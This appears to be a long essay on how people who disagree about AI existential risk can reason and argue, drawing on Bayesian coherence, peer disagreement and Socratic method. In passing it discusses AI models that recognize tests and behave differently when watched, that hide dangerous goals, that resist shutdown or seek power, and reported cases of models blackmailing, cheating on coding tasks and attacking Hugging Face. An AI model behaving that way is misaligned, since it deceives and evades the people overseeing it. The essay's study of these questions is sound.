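Anna and Ben see the same clean test result but disagree about how likely the model is to recognize tests, whatever its goals. Both expect a harmless model to get a clean result 60% of the time. Anna thinks the model is 90% likely to recognize tests, so she expects a harmful model to get a clean result 82% of the time. The result therefore raises her estimate that the model is harmful from 40% to 48%. Ben thinks the model is only 10% likely to recognize tests, so he expects a harmful model to get a clean result 18% of the time, and his estimate falls from 10% to 3%.

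Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. This can happen if the evidence depends on the disputed claim and also on something else they disagree about. If it depends only on the claim, and they agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction. In one of the paper's examples, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. They draw opposite conclusions about which player is stronger because each thinks a different player has the white pieces.

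In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. The supporters became more confident that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more confident that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns and looked at whether the engineers contained them, while the opponents saw any breakdown as a sign of danger.

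Jern and colleagues claim only that the results don't prove the participants irrational, not that the participants actually reasoned this way. How often polarization occurs without bias in real life is a separate question. When they simulated situations that allow it, using randomly chosen probabilities, two people moved apart in only about 5% to 12% of cases. Bias therefore remains a plausible explanation whenever people concerned about AI risk and skeptics both claim support from the same news.

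When the same evidence moves people apart because they hold different assumptions, they can investigate those assumptions. Anna and Ben would both find the clean result slightly alarming if engineers established that the model recognizes tests, and reassuring if they established that it does not. The two should therefore find out whether the model can recognize a test instead of arguing about the result.

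### Whether different priors are defensible

The discussion so far has taken each side's prior as given, but if one side's prior is unjustified, the other can object even when both update perfectly. According to Aumann, the economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that people differ in what they want but not in what they find probable, when the standard theory derives both separately for each person. The comparison is limited because, unlike a preference for tea over coffee, a 0.1% estimate of extinction risk may be badly mistaken.

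In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) asks where priors come from. If a woman learned that she believed fleas could sing only because an experimenter had altered her brain, she would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson thinks that being more optimistic than her sister because they happened to inherit different genes may be just as irrational as keeping that belief.

Hanson proposes a condition called pre-rationality. He supposes that each person had beliefs, which he calls a pre-prior, before knowing which priors people would receive. A person is pre-rational if her actual prior is what she would get by updating her pre-prior on which prior each person received.

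Suppose Anna received a prior of 25% for an AI catastrophe and Ben received 0.1%. If Anna is pre-rational, her pre-prior must give catastrophe a 25% chance in a world with the priors assigned this way, but only 0.1% in a world where chance had swapped them. She must therefore believe a catastrophe is 250 times as likely in the first world as in the second. But if she thinks the priors came from genes or upbringing, she has no reason to believe that swapping them would change the chance of catastrophe.

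Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. To keep a prior that differs from Ben's, Anna must believe that whatever formed hers is more reliable than whatever formed his. She can't defend this belief by citing what she has learned about AI, because that is information she could share with Ben.

One objection is that nobody ever had a pre-prior. Hanson acknowledges this, but it is not obvious why beliefs a person never held should constrain the ones she has. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a related doubt from the economist Faruk Gul, who questions whether common priors make sense when there was no stage before people received their information.

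Another objection is that people don't choose what causes their priors, including the priors they use to judge other priors. A person who gave up every belief with an accidental origin would have no beliefs left to reason from. This objection justifies having some prior, but it gives Anna no reason to trust hers more than Ben's.

Hanson's pre-rationality condition also doesn't determine which prior the two should share. They could average their probabilities, which gives about 12.6%, or take the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 1.8%, a sevenfold difference in the estimated risk.

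The argument has had little scrutiny. Twelve years later, Hanson reported in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that journals had rejected the original paper eight times before it appeared and that it had only 17 citations. A later commentary, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, describes the argument as "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. It at least raises a useful question for both sides: why do they think their own starting point is better than their opponent's?

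### Whether to defer to an equally able opponent

A person who can't explain why her starting point is better might consider moving towards her opponent's view. Philosophers discuss this as peer disagreement, where an epistemic peer is someone as likely as she is to be right about the question if they disagree. According to the equal weight view, she should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own. Kelly (2010) describes two people who watch the same horse race and disagree about which horse won. On the equal weight view, both should suspend judgment until they learn more.

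Elga (2006) argues that people should not favour their own judgement over that of someone they consider equally good. Suppose that two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a long series of races, and that whenever they disagree about the result, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After many disagreements she will be almost certain that she is the better judge, although she has never checked any of the results. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that the friend should have been only 50% confident each time.

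Elga allows people to dismiss some opinions. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates $28 each and the other $280, the first can be confident that the second made a mistake, because before doing the sum she would have expected any answer that seemed crazy to her to be wrong. But if the second friend finds $28 equally crazy, and each has been wrong in about half of their past disputes of this kind, this reasoning no longer favours the first friend's answer. The concerned and the skeptics often find each other's estimates absurd, and this alone favours neither side.

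Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that the equal weight view undermines itself. Not everyone accepts the view, and anyone who does must become less confident in it on meeting a peer who rejects it. The rival right-reasons view allows the person who assessed the evidence correctly to stand firm, but this offers little guidance when both people believe they assessed it correctly.

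The most common worry about the equal weight view is that it would force people to suspend judgment on almost every interesting question. Elga replies that people who disagree about such questions seldom count each other as peers. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and does not have to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

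The dispute about AI has the same structure. A concerned person who sets aside the question of catastrophe will still think skeptics are wrong about whether AI can develop its own goals and whether people can always switch it off. Field's survey found that answers to such questions tend to be correlated. Each side can therefore see the other as intelligent and well informed but unreliable on this subject. This may help explain why months of contact between able people changed so few minds.

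Elga's account convincingly describes how people behave, but as a justification it makes dogmatism too easy. Ann has no independent check on the questions about souls and rights either. If counting disagreements about horse races doesn't entitle her to conclude that she is the better judge, it is hard to see why counting disagreements about ethics would. On this account, the more two people disagree, the less each has to listen to the other. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* raises a similar concern about standing firm in general, using the example of two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his own view or look for more evidence.

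A stricter rule would require people to set aside all the related questions before judging an opponent. A concerned researcher could then no longer dismiss a skeptic for believing that people can always switch AI off, but she would also have little basis for judging him an equal. She could look at his forecasting record on other subjects, though for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, that record may be weak evidence of how well he judges AI.

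## Arguing from the opponent's own premises

People who have no reason to defer to each other can still argue. But an argument needs premises, and the concerned and the skeptics reject many of each other's premises. An old way around this problem is to start from the opponent's own beliefs and show that they conflict.

### Why argument may need common ground

Most arguments work because the people arguing already agree on a great deal that they don't mention. Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985, reprinted 2005) gives the example of two people planning their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last. The other wants to go to the supermarket last, so that the ice cream doesn't melt. The first replies that traffic that way is horrible at this time of day, and the second points out that it is Saturday. These remarks count as reasons only because both people know the local roads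 and want fresh fish and frozen ice cream.

People in an ordinary dispute also agree on how to settle it. Two baseball fans who disagree about a player's record can look it up. If one of them rejects record books in general, the other has nothing left to appeal to.

A deep disagreement, in Fogelin's sense, is a clash over the framework for argument. One of his examples is affirmative action quotas. Opponents argue that quotas help some individuals who never suffered discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another and owes it redress. The two sides can agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree, because one thinks that only individuals have moral claims and the other thinks that groups have them too. Fogelin concludes that argument is impossible in such cases because the shared background it depends on is missing, which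 leaves only persuasion.

By this standard, much of the AI dispute is not deep. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve gradually, but both could probably recognize a sudden jump. The dispute over Khlaaf and Andreessen's demand for testable claims comes closer to being deep.

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), Feldman replies that even deep disagreements can be resolved rationally. Suppose two fans disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and each finds support in an equally trustworthy encyclopedia. Until they have a reason to trust one book more, both should suspend judgment. They then no longer disagree, although the question remains open. Feldman thinks people should likewise suspend judgment about a framework claim, such as "groups have moral standing", if the evidence for and against it is balanced.

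Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Feldman's notion of resolution is superficial and that Fogelin meant something more substantial. The objection has some force in the AI dispute, because governments must decide what to do even if everyone suspends judgment. But suspending judgment would require some people to change their position. Someone who calls the risk of catastrophe negligible would have to withdraw that claim, and Yampolskiy would have to withdraw his 99% estimate. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can say "nobody knows" and give up very little, as Hinton's remarks suggest.

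Dale Turner and Larry Wright distinguish a modest claim in Fogelin's essay, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from a more radical one, that no rational means can. If only the modest claim is true, people whom no argument could persuade may still have good reason to change their minds when they see what happens.

### How to borrow an opponent's beliefs

Fogelin's pessimism depends on the assumption that people argue from premises they share. But a person can also argue from premises that only her opponent holds. She collects statements that he accepts, derives a contradiction or an unwelcome conclusion from them, and leaves him to decide what to give up.

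Plato repeatedly portrays Socrates arguing from his opponent's own premises, a practice scholars call the elenchus, from a Greek word for testing or refutation. As Benson (2009) describes it in *Socratic Method*, Socrates asks a supposedly wise person a question, often how to define a virtue. He then gets the person to agree to several other statements and shows that together they imply the first answer is false.

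In one dialogue, for example, the general Laches defines courage as wise endurance of the soul. He also believes that someone who dives into a well without any skill is braver than an expert diver. But the unskilled diver's endurance seems less wise, so Laches's definition conflicts with his own judgment.

Socrates usually insists that people say what they really think. In *Plato's Philosopher*, Davidson quotes Socrates' angry reply when Protagoras offers to accept a premise just because Socrates wants him to. Socrates wants to test what the two of them believe, without any "if". The rule makes sense, because someone who accepts a statement only for the sake of argument can drop it as soon as it causes trouble, without giving up anything they believe.

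The opponent must also recognize the belief as his own. Socrates tells a young man named Polus that Polus would rather suffer injustice than commit it, which Polus firmly denies. Socrates means that this preference follows from Polus's other beliefs. As Benson points out, Socrates takes Polus through the deduction before treating the preference as something Polus has admitted. Someone worried about AI risk should be equally careful before telling a skeptic what he "really" believes about AI.

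In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke described this way of arguing as pressing "a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". He called it *argumentum ad hominem*, an argument directed at the person, and noted that the name was already in use. According to Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, logic textbooks now typically use the name for replies that attack the person who made a claim. An *ad hominem* argument in Locke's sense shows only what a particular person must accept if he keeps his principles, so someone with different principles can ignore it.

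The philosopher Henry Johnstone went much further in a 1952 article, arguing that all valid philosophical arguments are ad hominem in this older sense: they criticize a position on the basis of its own presuppositions (Finocchiaro, 2001). According to Crosswhite (2001), the article broke with Johnstone's earlier empiricism and left him to explain where an argument gets its authority.

Johnstone's thesis is too strong for the AI dispute as a whole, since much of that dispute concerns things people can observe. But the thesis fits the part about method rather well. If a skeptic dismisses predictions of extinction because nobody can test them, but also assures people that AI will never escape human control, a critic can ask how he tested that. To be consistent, he should either withdraw the assurance or relax his standard. The argument doesn't work against a skeptic who objects to untestable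 claims but doesn't offer the assurance.

### Must both sides accept the premises?

Indian Buddhists disagreed about whether one may argue from premises that only the opponent accepts (Yoshimizu 2013, *Reasoning-for-others in Candrakīrti's Madhyamaka thought*). The Madhyamaka school followed Nāgārjuna, a second-century philosopher who denied that things ultimately have any existence of their own. Its members wanted to debate people who believed that things do have such existence. But by the sixth century, many Buddhists had adopted the rules of the logician Dignāga, which required both parties to accept the subject of an argument and the reason offered. A Madhyamaka philosopher who followed these rules seemed forced to accept the things he denied.

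In the sixth century, Bhāviveka kept Dignāga's rule by letting debaters treat things as real in the everyday sense and set aside whether they are ultimately real. In the seventh century, Candrakīrti thought this compromise failed because a Madhyamaka philosopher could not accept the things his opponents believed in, even at the everyday level. He would have to either give up his doctrine or break the rule.

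Candrakīrti preferred a form of argument called *prasaṅga*, or "consequence", in which the debater assumes the opponent's thesis and shows that it leads to something the opponent cannot accept. The rival Sāṃkhya school, for instance, held that things arise from themselves. Buddhapālita, an earlier Madhyamaka writer, replied that a thing that already exists has no need to arise, and that if it arose anyway it would never stop arising. Candrakīrti defended this reply, which doesn't depend on any Madhyamaka doctrine. He compared debates to lawsuits, in which a defendant may lose because of his own words or a witness's, but never because of the plaintiff's.

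He persuaded few people in India. Yoshimizu believes he was probably the only Indian philosopher of his school to reject the rule. Later members of the school complied with it by arguing that the two sides need only agree on how things appear to them.

Dignāga himself allowed the *prasaṅga*, but only as a refutation, not as a proof. In his example, a school held that sound is permanent because it has no form. A critic could reply that actions have no form either, so they would have to be permanent too, which the school denied. This shows that the school's reason is bad, but sound might still be permanent for some other reason.

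A critic who wants to prove that sound is impermanent needs premises that are true, not just accepted by his opponent. He could argue that a permanent sound would always be audible and that no sound is always audible. Similarly, according to *Reverberations of Dharmakirti's Philosophy*, the later logician Dharmakīrti accepted a *prasaṅga* as a legitimate means of proof only if it pointed to a correct argument in the reverse direction.

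Candrakīrti therefore seems right about refutation, and Bhāviveka about proof. Someone worried about AI can show that a skeptic's view is untenable using only the skeptic's beliefs, but she needs premises of her own to show that AI is dangerous. Bhāviveka's compromise may help her find premises the skeptic also accepts. For example, two people who disagree about whether an AI system can really have goals may still agree that it behaves as if it were trying to avoid being switched off, and they can argue from that shared observation.

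Even Candrakīrti's method needs some common ground. Both people must regard a contradiction as a fault and accept the steps that lead to it.

### From a tension to a contradiction

Imagine a skeptic who accepts all four of these statements:

1. AI systems will become better than people at nearly all cognitive work.
2. Nobody can yet guarantee that such systems will pursue the aims their makers intend.
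3. Companies and governments will compete to deploy these systems.
4. The risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible.

All four statements could be true, although the first three may seem to a concerned person to rule out the fourth. Engineers might, for example, learn to guarantee the systems' aims before anyone deploys them. The first three are still in tension with the fourth because they give the skeptic a reason to worry.

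To turn the tension into a contradiction, the concerned person needs a bridging premise, an unstated claim that connects the statements. The simplest is "If the first three statements are true, the risk is not negligible." Nobody can consistently accept both this premise and all four statements.

Such a premise is suspiciously easy to find. Fogelin points out that anyone can make an argument formally valid by adding a premise of the form "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion", and he dismisses this as hand-waving. In this case, the skeptic would be conceding the whole dispute in one step. The concerned person will learn more if she divides the bridge into smaller claims and asks which of them the skeptic rejects:

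| What the concerned person needs to add | How the skeptic may refuse |
|---|---|
| Nobody will be able to guarantee the systems' aims by the time they are ready | Engineers will solve the problem as they build |
| Competition will lead someone to deploy the systems anyway | Customers and regulators will reject systems they can't trust |
| Some of these systems may well have dangerous aims | AI systems are tools and have no aims of their own |
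| People may well be unable to stop such a system | Well-behaved AI systems will stop it |
| The result could be extinction or permanent collapse | The damage would be serious but survivable |

A skeptic can restore consistency by rejecting any one of these. LeCun, for example, would reject the fourth. Even a skeptic who accepts all five might reply that each step is unlikely enough to make the combined risk negligible.

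The exercise is still worthwhile because it shows the two people where they differ, and it may help them agree on action. A skeptic who accepts that nobody can yet guarantee the systems' aims can support research on the problem without raising his estimate of the risk.

The concerned person can also argue from the skeptic's beliefs about other subjects. If the skeptic thinks that the builders of a nuclear reactor must show it is safe before they switch it on, she can ask why AI companies should not have to do the same. He must then accept the comparison, explain the difference, or change his mind about reactors.

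Fogelin recommends stating background principles openly, but warns that they often turn out to be false. If the concerned person has been relying on the principle that anything without a guarantee of safety is a serious danger, she will have to revise her argument, because stairs and bicycles would also count as serious dangers.

Skeptics can use the same method. Some concerned people expect an AI system that is clever enough to outwit humanity but pursues a goal its makers never intended. A skeptic may object that such a system would understand what its makers meant. However, the two expectations contradict each other only with the added premise that a system that understands what people want will also pursue it, and concerned people usually reject that premise.

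### Which belief to give up

If a person's beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them is false, but the contradiction does not show which. Gregory Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. As Benson explains, Vlastos asked how Socrates could claim to have proved an answer false when he had shown only that it conflicts with other statements, which he had not proved true. Laches could have kept his definition of courage by deciding that the expert diver is the braver one after all.

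Vlastos thought that Socrates must also have assumed that anyone with a false moral belief has true beliefs that imply its opposite. Potter discusses this assumption in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*. If it were so, people who removed every inconsistency from their moral beliefs would be left only with true ones. The assumption is doubtful in ethics and false for forecasts, since a person who wrongly expects AI progress to stop in 2030 may not believe anything that contradicts that forecast.

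*Socratic philosophizing* (2020) contrasts Vlastos's reading with Benson's. Benson thinks Socrates shows only that people lack the knowledge they claim to have, because someone who knew what courage is would not contradict himself about it. Similarly, a person who discovers that his beliefs about AI conflict has a reason to be less sure of all the beliefs involved, including his estimate of the risk, even if nobody can tell which one is wrong.

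Someone who believes a claim and learns that it implies something absurd can accept the absurdity or stop believing the claim. Gilbert Harman explained in *Change in View* (1986) why logic alone does not settle which he should do. Logic is about implication, or which statements follow from which. Inference, in Harman's sense, is a change in what a person believes. Harman adds that if a person sees no good way to repair an inconsistency, it may be reasonable to live with it for a while.

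Belief revision theory, a branch of logic that grew out of work by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson in the 1980s, describes how a person might choose which beliefs to give up when some of them conflict. One version ranks beliefs by how entrenched they are, meaning how unwilling the person would be to give them up. The person gives up the least entrenched of the beliefs responsible for the conflict and keeps as many of the others as possible.

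In the AI example, the skeptic's least entrenched belief is probably the bridging premise, which he may have accepted only a minute ago. A person who has worried about AI for years would find that premise obvious and give up the claim that the risk is negligible. Both would be following the theory correctly, because the theory takes each person's ranking of beliefs as given. A concerned person could make the test somewhat stricter by asking the skeptic how firmly he holds each belief before she shows him what they imply together. Otherwise he may decide afterwards that he never believed the inconvenient one.

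Davidson points out that people who make their beliefs consistent may lose knowledge as easily as gain it. Suppose that AI will in fact surpass people at nearly all cognitive work and that the risk is considerable. If the skeptic removes the contradiction by deciding that AI will never become that capable, he will have two false beliefs instead of one.

### What the method cannot reach

This method cannot change the mind of an opponent whose beliefs are consistent. LeCun's low estimate of the risk fits his beliefs about how AI will develop, and Yampolskiy's position may be equally consistent. Fogelin acknowledges that people on both sides of a deep disagreement can be unbiased, coherent and rigorous. Persuading such people requires evidence from outside their existing beliefs.

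As Locke warned, refuting one side does not prove the other right. If a concerned person refutes a skeptic's reasons for estimating the risk of catastrophe at 0.01%, that does not give the skeptic a reason to accept 50%. He might find better reasons for his old estimate, or conclude that nobody knows the risk.

People often confuse arguing from an opponent's premises with an accusation of hypocrisy, which Hitchcock lists as a modern kind of ad hominem. Critics can ask why people who think that AI may kill everyone work for companies that build it. Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic despite his high estimate of the risk. His job does not show that the estimate is wrong. Nor does it contradict the estimate, since he may believe that his research makes a catastrophe less likely.

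An accusation of hypocrisy is relevant when someone asks others to trust his word. When his behaviour makes sense only if he does not believe his own warnings, listeners have less reason to rely on them. They should still judge any arguments he gives on their merits.

### How people react to a contradiction

Socrates had limited success with this kind of argument. Benson counts 21 characters in Plato's dialogues whose claims to wisdom Socrates examines. None turns out to be wise, but only seven accept that they are ignorant. Others revise their answer, offer a new one or walk away. Plato wrote these conversations, so they are not evidence of how real people behave, but psychologists have studied that in experiments.

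Milton Rokeach described the best-known experiments in *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior* (1971). He asked university students to rank 18 values by importance. He then showed some of them that students at their university had, on average, ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that students there cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights tended to rank equality higher, and they compared the results with their own answers. A control group ranked the values but received none of this information.

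The single session apparently had a lasting effect. More than a year later, the students who had seen the results still ranked equality higher than before, and their rankings had changed more than the control group's. They were also more likely to respond when a civil rights organization invited them to join.

Rokeach and two colleagues tried the method outside the laboratory and reported the results in *The Great American Values Test* (1984). They broadcast a half-hour television programme in one part of Washington state and used a city where it was not shown for comparison. People who watched without interruption changed their values in the intended direction and later gave more money to related causes. This is weaker evidence than the original experiments because viewers chose whether to watch and how closely.

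These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to change minds by pointing out a conflict, but Rokeach also hinted at which way of resolving it was respectable. Students could have restored consistency by deciding that equality matters less to them, but after his comment about other people's freedom, few would have wanted to say so. A skeptic about AI doesn't face that pressure, because he can reject a bridging premise without seeming selfish. The students also changed how they ranked their values, which may be easier than changing a belief about what a technology will do.

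In *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (1997), Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier tested more directly which beliefs people give up to resolve a contradiction. They gave participants a conditional statement, a plain statement and the conclusion that follows from the two. An example would be "If the heating is on, the house is warm", "The heating is on" and "The house is warm". Participants then received information that contradicted the conclusion, which in this example could be that the house is cold, and chose which of the original statements to stop believing.

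The participants gave up the if-then statement more readily than the plain statement, although giving up either one would have removed the contradiction. This preference was stronger when the problems described everyday situations than when they used abstract symbols. The participants had no personal stake in the answers, so people who have defended a position in public for years may behave differently.

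The finding still suggests that a skeptic in the AI example will probably give up the bridging premise first. That premise is a conditional: if AI becomes this capable and companies deploy it without a guarantee of its aims, the risk is not negligible. It is also the claim the concerned person most wanted him to accept.

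## Exposing inconsistent probabilities in forecasts of AI risk

A skeptic who states his beliefs in words can avoid a contradiction by rejecting the premise that connects them. This is harder when he states them as probabilities, because the rules of probability already connect them, and few people who give percentages reject those rules. A critic can therefore show that his probabilities are inconsistent without having any view about AI herself.

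In a coherent set of probabilities, for example, the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't add up to 100%, and no claim is more probable than another claim that follows from it.

### Why incoherent estimates guarantee a loss

The usual argument for coherence treats a probability as a price. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it separately in the 1920s and 1930s. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 5% should think $5 a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

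Suppose Ben, a skeptic, gives a 10% chance that AI systems will learn to resist being shut down, a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a 1% chance of catastrophe overall. His first two estimates imply a 5% chance that AI systems resist shutdown and a catastrophe also happens, so he will pay $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if both happen. He will also sell, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe of any kind happens.

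Ben has now lost $4, and he can't win it back whatever happens. If there is no catastrophe, both tickets are worthless. If AI systems resist shutdown and a catastrophe happens, he collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on the other. If a catastrophe happens without any resistance to shutdown, he owes $100 and collects nothing. The person who trades with him doesn't need to know anything about AI to make a profit.

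The bets only serve to expose a mistake in Ben's estimates, so it doesn't matter that nobody would collect a bet on human extinction or that Ben could refuse to trade. He values a ticket that covers one kind of catastrophe at five times as much as a ticket that covers every kind. To resolve this contradiction, he must either raise his overall estimate to 5% or more or lower either of the other two.

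De Finetti also showed that incoherence makes forecasts less accurate. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Ben replaced his 5% and 1% with 3% for both, his total error would be smaller whatever happened, but only slightly. If no catastrophe occurred, it would fall from 0.0026 to 0.0018.

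*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the organizers of the 2023 collaboration between concerned people and skeptics looked for mistakes like Ben's. Participants estimated three probabilities for each of several dozen possible events: the chance of the event, the chance of catastrophe if it happened, and the overall chance of catastrophe. These imply a fourth, the chance of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen. Ben's would be about −4%, which is impossible.

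The organizers asked people whose answers were incoherent to revise them. Only six of 647 sets of answers remained incoherent, and the organizers dropped those and seven others that looked like mistakes. Careful forecasters therefore seem to make few errors of this simple kind, at least after a reminder. But each check covered only one set of answers, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that some sets may have been coherent by luck.

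### Expected changes must balance

A person who is sure that she will have good reason to be more worried next year should be more worried now. More generally, her current estimate of the risk must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one.

This limits how far a skeptic can expect his own view to change. Suppose Ben puts the risk at 0.1%, and let *q* be the chance that he will later put it at 1% or higher. Then:

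0.1% = *q* × (his average later estimate if he reaches 1%) + (1 − *q*) × (his average later estimate if he doesn't)

The first average is at least 1%, and the second is at least zero. So *q* × 1% can't exceed 0.1%, and *q* can't exceed 10%. *q* can be 10% only if Ben would otherwise become certain that no catastrophe will happen. If he would otherwise only halve his estimate to 0.05%, *q* is at most about 5%. By the same reasoning, he can assign at most a 2% chance to his estimate reaching 5%, and at most a 0.2% chance to it reaching 50%.

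A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% but sees a one-in-four chance that he will put it at 1% in a few years has contradicted himself. His estimate today should equal the average of the estimates he might hold later, weighted by their probability, and that average is at least 0.25%. This rule applies only to changes he expects to make for good reasons. If he thinks frightening headlines might sway him, he doesn't have to raise his estimate in advance.

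One skeptic in the collaboration ran into this rule while thinking about a forecast of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. The skeptic guessed that events in the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing that number, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. But an estimate can't rise in half of the possible futures unless it falls in the others, and even a fall to zero would only balance a doubling. The skeptic saw that the estimate might be too low and multiplied it by ten, then later by ten again, this time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

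People who are worried about AI risk must follow the same rule. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model will behave dangerously in a test, and that this would raise her estimate to 40%. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to about 21% if the model behaves well, rather than leave it at 25%.

Good behaviour may still change her estimate very little if she expected it. If she had given dangerous behaviour only a 2% chance, a good result would lower her estimate only to 24.7%. A concerned person who barely lowers their estimate after a reassuring test may be coherent, as long as they lower it at least slightly.

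The concerned participants in the collaboration accepted this in at least one important case. They would be less worried if evaluators had found no AI systems by 2030 that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

Under the rule, either result can be the reassuring one. One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Ume, would have had the opposite reaction to that finding, lowering their estimate from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a system with such abilities would probably reveal them only if it meant no harm. Since Ume gave the finding a 6% chance, its absence would have to raise the estimate to about 64%.

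### Are predictions of doom unfalsifiable?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes much the same complaint as Khlaaf and Andreessen, but about one book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, and they say others accuse its work of endangering the world.

The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones. It also argues that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list supporting cases, including models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on programming tasks or drove users to delusion.

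Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are rare and very human, so they are poor evidence of alien motives. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch a system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to an AI's friendly words because its developers trained it to produce them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. He could be planning that, but they argue that nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

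They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that today's language models would be so easy to make friendly. When the models turned out that way, the two said their theory had allowed for it all along.

Under the balance rule, Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss friendly behaviour as evidence and still count the blackmail. They could argue that a dangerous AI and a harmless one would behave in the same way for now. But then the two would be equally likely to behave well and equally likely to behave badly, so neither friendly behaviour nor the blackmail would help us tell which kind we have.

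Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can coherently treat a model's friendliness as weak evidence against their theory and misbehaviour as strong evidence for it, provided that misbehaviour is rare whether or not the theory is true. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being caught in serious misbehaviour if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Catching one model doubles the odds that the theory is true, while each model with a clean record lowers them by about 5%. About 13 independent clean records would cancel one incident, so someone who counts the incidents has to count the clean records too.

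S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, gives a reason to think that today's models offer little reassurance. No existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with dangerous goals would have little reason to act on them. Current models are also likely to know when someone is testing them. This argument is plausible, but it creates a problem for people concerned about AI risk, because the better it explains why dangerous goals would stay hidden, the less anyone can learn about those goals from today's models.

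A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues defends the theory differently, arguing that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical instead of empirical. The commenter's reasons are that the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers do produce an example, critics dismiss it as artificial.

People can have good reason to expect something that has never happened. An engineer can predict that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, because she relies on a theory that has passed tests on other bridges. Barnett and colleagues ask only for similar support, in the form of testable predictions about earlier AI systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. Their request seems fair, especially to make of people who are almost certain of doom.

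The critics' theory has a similar weakness. They expect developers to keep AI safe the way manufacturers have made cars and planes safer, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appear. This is also a claim about systems that nobody has built, and today's friendly chatbots fit both theories fairly well. Barnett and colleagues cite the growing controllability of OpenAI's models as evidence for their view, so they must count failures of control as evidence against it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, about eight months after the essay appeared, is an obvious candidate for such a failure.

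### An estimate must match its parts

A forecaster can also contradict himself by giving an overall estimate that doesn't fit his answers about the steps leading to it. The best-known list of steps comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He originally gave these probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier steps hold:

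| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities and can plan strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
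| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.1% must reject at least one of the six numbers by a wide margin. If he disagreed only about whether the systems' power-seeking would grow until humanity lost control, he would have to lower that probability from 40% to about 0.8%. He can use the list to replace a vague sense that the risk is tiny with a specific claim that he can defend.

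Superforecasters who have answered Carlsmith's questions have tended to get much lower results than he did. One skeptic in the collaboration had put the overall risk at 0.2%, but their answers to Carlsmith's questions implied about 0.002%, a hundredth of that. The forecaster had been "hedging up", partly because the events were so far away and partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. They revised their estimate to 0.1%, still about 50 times what their answers implied.

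The two figures could be consistent, because Carlsmith's steps cover only one route to catastrophe and the rest of the 0.1% could come from others, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon. But the forecaster didn't give this reason and thought the two questions had the same intent. Another skeptic lowered an estimate from 1.5% to 1% to match calculations made for a different question in the study.

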